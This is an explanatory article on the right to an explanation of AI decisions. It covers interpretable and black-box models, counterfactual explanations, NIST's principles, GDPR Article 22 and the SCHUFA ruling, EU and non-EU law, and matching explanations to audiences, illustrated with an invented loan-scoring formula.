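# Explaining AI decisions: who is owed an explanation, when, and by what method

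## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explaining an AI decision means telling someone, in terms they can follow, why an AI system produced a particular result about a person. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers use them to screen job applications, and courts in the United States consult them on bail and parole. A decision counts as an AI decision whether the system makes it alone or a member of staff makes it after seeing the system's output. The affected person is the one the decision is about, the provider is the organisation that develops or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

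*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces AI explainability to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that ran on rules written by human specialists. The rules multiplied until users could no longer follow them, and computer scientists began looking for ways to make the programs understandable. Interest revived around 2016, when neural networks with many layers were spreading and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

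*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) found no consensus on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but note that some practitioners use "interpretability" for understanding a whole system and "explainability" for accounting for one decision to a user. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, notes the inconsistency and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term for the property of a system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The reference to a given audience matters because an account that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a person whom the bank turned down.

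### From features to a decision

When someone applies for a loan, the lender cannot know whether she will repay it, so it relies on features, meaning information, such as income or existing debt, that tends to correlate with repayment. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model fitted to data about past borrowers uses the features x to estimate the probability of repayment p(x), and the lender approves the loan if p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold t.

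The lender has to choose the threshold, because data alone cannot determine it. Raising it reduces defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish the points at which the sequence can fail. The file may contain false features, or the model may misjudge the probability from correct ones. Even with an exact probability, some decisions will turn out wrong, because someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying may still default.

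An invented lender with a very simple model makes this concrete. It works in points instead of probabilities, with a higher score standing for a better prospect of repayment:

Score = 50 + income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. Her score is 50 + 30 − 24 − 10 = 46, which is 14 points short, so the lender refuses her. The formula also shows that each thousand euros of debt lowers her score by two points, and that the missed payment lowers it by ten, the same as five thousand euros of debt.

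The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a score that adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999. In March, Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that consumers would be able to calculate it themselves. For the payment defaults criterion, SCHUFA says a person with no default on file gets 264 points and a person who has just settled one gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two.

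SCHUFA supplies only the score, though. A bank or phone company decides what to do with it, often using other data as well. SCHUFA says around 25 percent of companies have switched from its older industry scores to the new one, so a consumer may correctly work out a score that played no part in the refusal. The invented applicant would have a milder version of this problem if the lender told her about the 46 but not the 60.

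### Readable models and black boxes

The lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Its opposite is a black-box model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. If the lender kept its formula secret, the formula would be a black box to the applicant, even though the lender's own staff could work through it by hand.

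How simple a model must be depends on the field and the reader, and Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible. For data in tables, she suggests using few features, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors. The invented lender will also later replace its formula with a black-box model, and the same applicant will have to deal with it.

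The type of model affects when an explanation can exist. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation exists from the start. This is a design-stage explanation, because the builders made it possible through how they designed the system. Planned logs of each decision also belong in this category. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that auditors generally need such logs to trace which factors contributed to a result.

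A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Many of these methods work without access to the model's internals, by feeding in chosen inputs and observing the outputs. Some, called feature attribution methods, give each feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. Others look for a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes in the input would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have brought an offer. The invented applicant has several counterfactuals. She would have scored exactly 60 with either a debt of 5 instead of 12 or an income of 44 instead of 30.

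An explanation can also be local, which means that it accounts for one decision, or global, which means that it describes how the model behaves overall. Beaudouin and colleagues use "post hoc" as another name for "local", and this invites confusion, because the two distinctions cut across each other. The loan case can fill all four combinations:

| | One decision (local) | The whole model (global) |
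|---|---|---|
| Design-stage | The applicant's own sum: 50 + 30 − 24 − 10 = 46 | The formula and the threshold of 60 |
| Post hoc | "With a debt of 5 you would have passed", found by trying out inputs | A simpler model that imitates the original's outputs |

### Four purposes

Wachter and colleagues name three things an explanation might do for the person affected by a decision: help her understand why it was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result in future. A fourth purpose, mostly relevant to other people, is to help them oversee or repair the system.

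Understanding is the least demanding of the four. The applicant wants to know which of her circumstances affected the decision and by how much, whether or not she plans to act on it.

An applicant who was refused a loan and wants one next year needs recourse, the steps by which an affected person can obtain a different decision next time. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that recourse starts from the assumption that the refusal was right and that both she and her score have to change. Contestation, which is arguing that a decision was wrong and should be reversed, starts from the suspicion that she would have repaid the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), adds that the relationship between the parties also changes. Advice on recourse suits a cooperative setting, but a person contesting a decision is opposing an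 institution that may lose trust or face liability if she finds an error.

Oversight and repair concern the model more than the applicant. A developer wants to find a bug, an auditor to judge whether the system is fit for use, and a regulator to know whether it complies with the law. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model as a question of justification, which rests largely on evidence about the model's record across all applicants. They assign that work to experts because ordinary applicants can hardly be expected to test a model's reliability.

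An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 5 gives her a target for next year, but doesn't help her show that the lender recorded her debt wrongly. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, presents a selection of striking complaints and makes no claim about how common they are. One came from a person who knew that housing counted towards the score but still asked what a flat had to do with their finances.

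### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes four principles that explanations of AI decisions should meet in its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312; Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The principles apply only to AI systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable, and which systems those are depends largely on the law.

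The first principle requires only that the system give evidence or reasons for its output or for the process behind it. It sets no standard for the quality of the explanation, so a letter that read "refused on credit grounds" would satisfy it.

The second is that the explanation be meaningful, so that its intended audience understands it. What is meaningful depends on what they already know and why they want the explanation. The formula alone might be enough for the lender's analyst, while the applicant may be better off with her own sum written out and a sentence about the threshold.

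Explanation accuracy, the third principle, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Much of the research literature calls this faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. The applicant's sum describes the lender's calculation exactly, even if she would have repaid the loan. A lender can also refuse someone who would have defaulted and give her a false reason. Explanation accuracy is also in tension with the second principle, because a full technical account may be too much for a lay reader, and a short, clear one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues accept this and let the level of detail depend on the audience.

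Under the fourth principle, knowledge limits, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a program for identifying birds should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when shown a blurred photograph of a bird. SCHUFA has a similar rule, although it does not present it as an admission of ignorance. While a person has an unpaid default on file, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the enquiring company only that the default exists. The invented lender has no such rule, so its formula will return a number for anybody, including people quite unlike the borrowers it was built on.

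### Why a plausible explanation can be false

Of the four, accuracy is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because a false explanation can be as convincing as a true one. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of the missed payment. She would probably believe it, since lenders dislike missed payments and hers did lower her score by ten points. But without the missed payment she would have scored 56, and the lender would still have refused her.

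That error is easy to catch because the formula is visible. With a black box, the explanation often comes from a second model that imitates the first, and Rudin's central objection is that the imitation can match the outputs while using different features. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are themselves correlated with race, and that COMPAS does not appear to combine its factors in the simple additive way ProPublica's model assumed. Race could therefore have helped the imitation match the scores even if COMPAS never used it. She does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, since the tool is secret and outsiders can only infer what it does.

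Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, since a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the black box unnecessary. This argument is persuasive when the explanation is a second model that imitates the whole of the first. If the two agree on 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it. The argument is less persuasive for narrower statements. "With a debt of 5 you would have been approved" leaves out most of the lender's formula but is still exactly true of it. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and telling the two apart requires testing the explanation against the model.

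People can also give inaccurate explanations of their own decisions without lying. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which people misremember what they chose and then give reasons for choices they never made. A loan officer who looks at a score and refuses an applicant may likewise be sincere but mistaken when explaining why.

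## Deciding which decisions need an explanation

Laws that entitle people to an explanation of an AI decision differ mainly in what triggers the entitlement. Under EU data protection law, the entitlement depends on how much of the decision a machine made. Canada's federal government grades decisions by how much damage they can do, and US credit law covers every refusal, whether a person or a program made it. The invented applicant with her score of 46 would be entitled to an explanation under most of these rules, though the lender could avoid some of them by slightly changing its procedure.

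### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

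The claim to an explanation comes from Article 15, which gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. For decisions under Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which applies even when one of the exceptions makes the decision lawful. A deployer's duty to supply that information therefore often depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

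The invented lender refuses everyone who scores below 60 without anyone looking at the file, so the applicant can rely on both articles. If a loan officer read each file and could overrule the score, the applicant would lose the right to the logic, although she could still ask for a copy of her data. She would keep that right if the officer merely signed off on the formula's result. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

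Companies also used to be able to avoid explaining a decision by splitting the work between two of them. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether that argument was right.

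In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU ruled against the company. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary that quotes the ruling, explains that calculating someone's probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The court's press release describes this as the score playing a "determining role".

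Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the judges relied partly on the German court's factual finding that too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also wanted to close a gap described in the law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank would have owed her an explanation that it generally could not give.

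Under this test, a score's legal status depends on how its buyers use it. Suppose a credit bureau had supplied the invented applicant's score of 46. If the lender refused 98 of every 100 applicants who scored below 60, the bureau would have made the decision and would owe her an explanation. If the lender read those applicants' files and approved 40 of every 100, the bureau could plausibly reply that it had only advised. The ruling doesn't specify the refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision, and the applicant can't find out her lender's rate.

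In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported one of the largest penalties under Article 22. Uber's own system had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

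The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling on the fine of 824,990,000 euros.

### Decisions that a machine only influences

The word "solely" gives a deployer a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person never changes a decision. Newer EU laws weaken this incentive by covering decisions that a human makes with a machine's help.

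Under the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), a consumer can ask a lender to explain clearly how it assessed her creditworthiness if the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. She can also give her own view and ask for a person to review the assessment. A lender that uses a formula cannot avoid these duties by having an officer read the file, because the formula is still involved. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages, and member states have had to apply the national laws implementing it since 20 November 2026.

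Drivers have a similar right under the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. A platform must explain decisions that an automated system took or supported, and must give written reasons when it restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account. The directive also requires a human to make the decision to suspend, but the platform must still explain that decision. Under Article 22 alone, adding a human reviewer might have reduced the explanation the platform owed the driver.

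The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a wider rule. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain an explanation from the deployer if three conditions hold. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Only the last condition depends on her own view, so she has no claim over a trivial decision, however strongly she objects to it.

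Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, managing workers and sorting patients in emergency care. Article 86 leaves out critical infrastructure. In May 2026 the European Commission reviewed the list and concluded that it needed no immediate change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

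BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such explanations. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the borrower will usually rely on the Consumer Credit Directive and the driver on the Platform Work Directive.

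Article 86 has two further limits. Many medical AI systems count as high-risk because they are medical devices, which come under a different annex from the one Article 86 covers. A patient whose scan a program misread may therefore have no claim under Article 86, while a patient whom a program placed too low in an emergency queue does have one. The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes rules written only by people. If the lender's staff had made up the weights in the formula themselves, Article 86 would not apply, but the GDPR would, because it has no such condition.

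### When the rights apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, chiefly because technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products such as medical devices.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Sozialministerium, the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, gave that date before the change. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the new regulation keeps the existing dates for obligations it does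 not specifically address.

It is less clear who can use the right today. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. Under a transitional rule in Article 111, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed duties start, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only once the system's design changes significantly. Read literally, this would free a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept using its current system.

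There is also a good argument that the transitional rule does not suspend Article 86. The regulation's preamble describes the rule as a grace period that lets existing systems stay on the market without new requirements or certificates, and it does not mention the rights of affected persons. If the rule did suspend Article 86, the legislature would have left the article's start date at August 2026 while giving it almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court settles the point, a cautious deployer would treat the right to an explanation as already in force.

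A separate bill, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if its staff could have made the decision themselves. That would make it easier to refuse loans automatically, though an applicant refused this way would still be entitled under Article 15 to the logic behind the decision.

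Member states have resisted the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the Council appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main points, on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, and mentions no change to automated decisions. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only then, and the existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime.

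### Rules outside the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal bodies since 2019, classifies systems by the impact of their decisions. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have a moderate impact that is probably reversible. Level III decisions have a high impact that is difficult to undo, and Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is irreversible.

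The duty to explain grows with the level. In the original 2019 text, a page of frequently asked questions about common results was enough at Level I. At Level II, a person refused a benefit or service could ask for an explanation. At Levels III and IV, the department had to send one with every refusal. The Treasury Board, which issues the directive, has revised it since, but the four levels remain. Their weakness is that the department must assess its own system, and must do it before anyone has felt the effects.

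The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies the same rule to every credit refusal, whatever the amount requested and whether a neural network or a branch manager made the decision. The lender must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Lenders have complied with this duty since the 1970s, through several generations of scoring technology. This is good evidence that a business with orderly records on each applicant can afford to explain every refusal, but it is weak evidence about whether a hospital could do the same.

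Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make most significant decisions by solely automated means, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell the person about the decision and let her object, reach a human and contest the result. The Act defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement, so a British lender can still avoid these duties by having an officer actually make the decision.

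California's privacy regulator has adopted a test close to the European one. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado went further. Its 2024 AI law, as first passed, required a deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision whenever AI had been a "substantial factor" in it. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026.

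### Four cases

The table applies the main tests to the loan refusal and three other decisions. The Canadian levels are estimates of what would apply if a federal department had made each decision.

| Test | Loan refusal | Suspended driver account | Hospital triage suggestion | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if nobody reviews the score | Yes, if the block is automatic | Arguably, if staff almost always follow it | No, the effect is too slight |
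| EU rules for the sector | Yes, for consumer credit | Yes, for platform work | No | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Listed, but the credit rule comes first | Listed, but the platform rule comes first | Yes, in emergency care | Not listed |
| Canadian scale | Level II | Level II, or III if permanent | Level III or IV | Level I |
| US credit law | Yes | No | No | No |

The film recommendation fails every test that depends on significance, and few people would want it to pass. The triage suggestion can do the most harm of the four, but the GDPR may not cover it because a nurse makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling might bring it under the GDPR, since nurses who follow the program in almost all cases are "drawing strongly" on its output. But that ruling concerned two separate companies, and it is uncertain whether the courts would extend it to a program and a nurse in the same hospital.

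### Harm, reversibility and cost

Nobody proposes explaining every decision, so some threshold is necessary. Beaudouin and colleagues use an economic test, in which an explanation is worth giving only when its total benefit to society exceeds its cost. They count seven kinds of cost, including designing the explanation, storing decision records, losing accuracy if the provider has to use a simpler model, and exposing trade secrets.

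Suppose that adding reasons to a lender's refusal letter costs 5 euros, and that one refusal in fifty rests on a false entry that the applicant would notice only if she saw the reasons. The lender then spends 250 euros for each error found. This is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs an applicant more than 250 euros, which it easily can if she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Spending that much to find a bad film recommendation would not be worthwhile, since it wastes only a few seconds.

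In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues observe that societies generally demand an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, when there is value in knowing whether it was wrong, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. The third condition makes sense for courts, which would otherwise receive more requests than they could handle. But it would be circular to make a loan applicant's right to an explanation depend on it, because she cannot suspect that the lender recorded her debt wrongly until she learns that debt lowered her score.

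The cost of an explanation also depends partly on the deployer's choice of model. With the invented formula, an explanation costs almost nothing because the sum already exists. If the lender later switches to a black-box model, explaining becomes expensive, and a rule that excused expensive explanations would reward the lender for switching. The extra cost should count in the lender's favour only to the extent that the new model makes better decisions.

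Under Canada's scale, the harder a decision is to undo, the more explanation is due. For a loan or a suspended account, this is right up to a point, since an explanation helps the person get the decision reversed while that is still possible. But if a patient has already suffered lasting harm in a waiting room, an explanation comes too late to help her, though it may help her family hold the hospital to account and may protect the next patient. To prevent harm from an irreversible decision, the explanation has to reach the nurse before she acts.

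### Accuracy in place of explanation

Even there, some philosophers doubt that an explanation is what the nurse most needs. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were justified in using these drugs because there was evidence that they worked. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a plausible explanation can mislead, and testing a system's accuracy for a particular task matters more than explaining how it reaches its results.

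The argument is strong for tasks where someone later learns the right answer. If a program reads scans for tumours, biopsies will show how often it was right. The argument is weaker for lending, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The invented lender can check its formula against the borrowers it accepted, but it refused the applicant with 46 points. London's comparison with drugs also depends on something like a clinical trial, and few organisations that use AI outside medicine run one.

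In medicine, too, an accurate model can be unsafe to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A readable model trained on the records had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their death rate. Using the pattern to send such patients home could have killed some of them. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers judged it too risky to use because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and nobody would have been able to tell.

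London could reply that a proper trial of the program in use would have exposed the problem. It would have, but at some risk to the patients in the trial, whereas a doctor reading the rule could spot the problem at once. The example supports letting experts inspect the model before it goes into use. It is weaker support for giving each patient an explanation, and on that narrower question London's case for evidence over explanation mostly holds. But accuracy cannot settle a choice of values. Even if a triage program predicts perfectly who will deteriorate, someone still has to decide whether a small chance of saving one patient outweighs longer pain for another, and patients can reasonably ask what the hospital decided.

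### Whether people are any easier to explain

Another objection is that the person who would otherwise make the decision is usually opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. People accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what her neurons were doing, even though the choice blindness experiments suggest that these reasons may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should give the kind of explanation people expect of one another, based on reasons rather than inner mechanics.

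This is a good argument against demanding the full workings of a neural network for every refused loan, but it doesn't justify demanding no explanation at all, and its authors don't claim it does. It also weakens the case for limiting the GDPR's rule to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer's private reasoning is as obscure as a program's, the applicant needs an explanation just as much when an officer decides. US credit law is more consistent here, since it requires the lender to explain a refusal however it was reached.

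There are still reasons to hold a program to a somewhat higher standard than a person. An officer with an odd prejudice affects only the people who come to her desk, while a faulty formula affects every applicant in the same way. Applicants can also ask the officer questions, and a manager or a court can question her later. They can question a program's score only if someone has built a way to do so.

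Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her justification on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her own interests to institutions that have power over her, rather than on a comparison of machines with people. The applicant needs to know the lender's rules beforehand so she can decide what to do about her debt. Afterwards, she needs to know how the lender applied them so she can object to a mistake. An institution that keeps its rules obscure leaves her to bear the consequences of a system she cannot navigate. Human bureaucracies can be just as obscure, so Vredenburgh's answer to the double standard is that opaque officials owe explanations too.

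Her argument also answers part of the worry about cost. To advocate for themselves, people need to know only the rule and how it applied to them, which is much less than a technical account of the model. The argument also explains, without any calculation, why the film recommendation falls below the threshold, because a viewer who dislikes the suggestion can ignore it and doesn't need to advocate for herself. The argument is strongest where people cannot realistically go elsewhere. It gives a borrower with ten competing lenders a weaker claim to an explanation than a driver who depends on one platform, but if all ten lenders buy the same score, she is in much the same position as the driver.

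Fraud detection is a hard case for the right to an explanation. If Uber told a suspended driver exactly which pattern of trips had aroused suspicion, dishonest drivers would learn to avoid that pattern. EU law partly accounts for this. Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring, and Article 86 allows exceptions in other laws. But a driver suspected of faking trips cannot defend herself unless she knows at least what she is suspected of and which trips are in question. The platform can usually tell her that much without revealing its detection method.

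## Working out who needs the explanation and what for

A lender that refuses one loan can receive half a dozen requests for an explanation, from people who will each use it differently. The applicant with 46 points wants to know what counted against her. The officer who handles her complaint has to decide whether to let the refusal stand, and a judge may have to reconstruct the decision two years later.

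### Six audiences for one refusal

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts audiences by their goals and by what they already know. Developers know the technology but not the field it is used in, and the reverse is true of operators such as doctors and bankers. Validators such as auditors know something of both, while the people affected, called "subjects", know little of either.

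That last rating is too low for the loan case. The applicant may never have heard of a scoring model, but she knows better than anyone at the lender what she owes and whether she missed a payment. She can use that knowledge only if the explanation includes the figures.

The scheme also groups a company's compliance staff with outside auditors and has no separate category for courts. The table below lists all three separately, because an internal reviewer can halt a system and a court can overturn a decision. The hypothetical lender refuses applicants automatically, so the employee who uses the output is the officer who reviews a refusal when an applicant asks.

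| Audience | Question | Action the answer supports | Detail and timing | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and are its facts right? | Correct an error, contest the refusal or plan for next year | Her three figures, the sum, the threshold of 60 and a contact, with the refusal | "Because of your missed payment", when she would have failed without it |
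| Loan officer | Should this refusal stand? | Confirm or reverse it | The sum, the source and date of each figure, and the formula's known weaknesses, before the review | A bare 46, which looks equally certain for ordinary and unusual applicants |
| Developer | Does the formula work as intended? | Fix or replace it | Weights, code and results for thousands of borrowers, before release and after each change | One striking case that is not typical |
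| Internal reviewer | Does the system meet the lender's own rules and the law? | Approve, restrict or halt it | Refusal and default rates by group and a log of changes, before launch and at intervals | Accuracy figures that cover only the people the lender accepted |
| Regulator | Does the lender treat applicants lawfully? | Order changes, impose a fine or close the case | Documents, logs and a sample of files, on request | Sample files that the lender picked itself |
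| Court or appeal body | Was this refusal lawful on the day? | Uphold it or order a remedy | The data, formula and threshold in use that day, perhaps years later | A rerun on the current formula |

The applicant, the officer and the court are asking about one refusal, while the other three are asking how the lender treats everyone. Good evidence on one question can be poor evidence on the other. A 95 percent repayment rate among the lender's borrowers reassures the internal reviewer, but the applicant can't use it to check whether the lender has her debt right. Nor can a regulator judge from the calculation in her case whether the formula penalises debt too heavily.

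The time people have to consider an explanation also varies by field. A loan officer can take a week over a review, but a nurse using a triage program needs a reason she can read in seconds.

The ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability has a longer list of stakeholders, including data providers, platform providers and the firms that integrate systems, and warns that these roles overlap. More usefully, it starts from what each person can do with an explanation. A developer can change the system and so needs to know about its inner workings. A loan applicant needs to hear about things she understands and controls, because she can't change the system. One person can also need different explanations at different times. For example, a judge may need one explanation to decide whether to use a bail tool at all, and another to decide whether to trust its score for one defendant.

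The specification also says that an explanation for an end user can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable if it means choosing which true things to mention, but risky if it means stating them less precisely. "Halve your debt and you should pass" is easier to remember than "reduce your debt to 5,000 euros", but if the applicant halved her debt to 6,000 euros, she would score 58 points and the lender would refuse her again.

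ISO/IEC also distinguish a rationale, the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, information sufficient to reach that decision whether or not the system used it. Either can count as an explanation under the specification. Suppose the applicant had changed jobs two months earlier, and the lender's rules let an officer refuse anyone that new to a job. Her job change would justify the refusal, but the formula didn't use it. If the lender gave it as the reason, she might wait a year and apply again with the same debt and the same score.

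According to the specification, people who use AI systems commonly want to be able to justify their own actions. An officer answering a complaint therefore has a motive to prefer an explanation that makes the refusal look sound, while the applicant needs to see where the refusal might be wrong. A lender can reduce this conflict by requiring the officer to give the rationale first and label any additional justification as such.

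### Six types of explanation

The most detailed official advice on matching explanations to audiences is *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It offers good practice and is not a binding code. Its chapter on content, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into six types.

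A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. For the applicant, these are her sum and the threshold. (The ICO uses "rationale" in much the same way as ISO/IEC.) A responsibility explanation covers who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review, and it can name a team instead of an individual. A data explanation covers what information the lender used about her and where it came from, and can also cover the data used to develop the model. If the lender has recorded her debt wrongly, this is the explanation that will let her find out.

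A fairness explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the lender treated her like similar applicants. The ICO suggests testing whether a person with the same characteristics but a different gender or ethnicity would get the same decision. The invented formula would always pass this test because it uses neither gender nor ethnicity. Passing would be weak evidence of fairness, since women and men may differ in average income and the formula's scores would reflect that difference. The ICO separately tells designers to look for such hidden proxies, which an internal reviewer who saw only the test result would miss.

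Safety and performance explanations cover accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for any one person. However, one of its examples wrongly recommends maximising precision to reduce false negatives. Precision is the share of a system's positive results that are correct, so raising it reduces false positives. A hospital that followed the example could get a cancer detector that missed more tumours.

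The sixth type, the impact explanation, covers what a decision may mean for the person and for society. It is often most useful before the decision is made. For example, an applicant might not apply if she knew that a refusal would make her next application harder.

Each type of explanation has a process part, about how the organisation built and runs the system, and an outcome part, about what happened in one case. Regulators and internal reviewers rely heavily on the process part. An organisation can easily write "we regularly test our models for fairness" in a letter, but that doesn't tell an applicant why she was refused.

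### How the setting changes the order

The ICO's *Task 1* recommends preparing the rationale and responsibility explanations first in most cases and choosing the others by setting. In recruitment, the fairness explanation comes next, because a model trained on past careers might favour people who went to all-male schools. For a program that looks for cancer in scans, the safety and performance explanation takes priority, because an unfamiliar image could make the program fail without warning. Higher stakes also call for a fuller explanation, as on Canada's scale.

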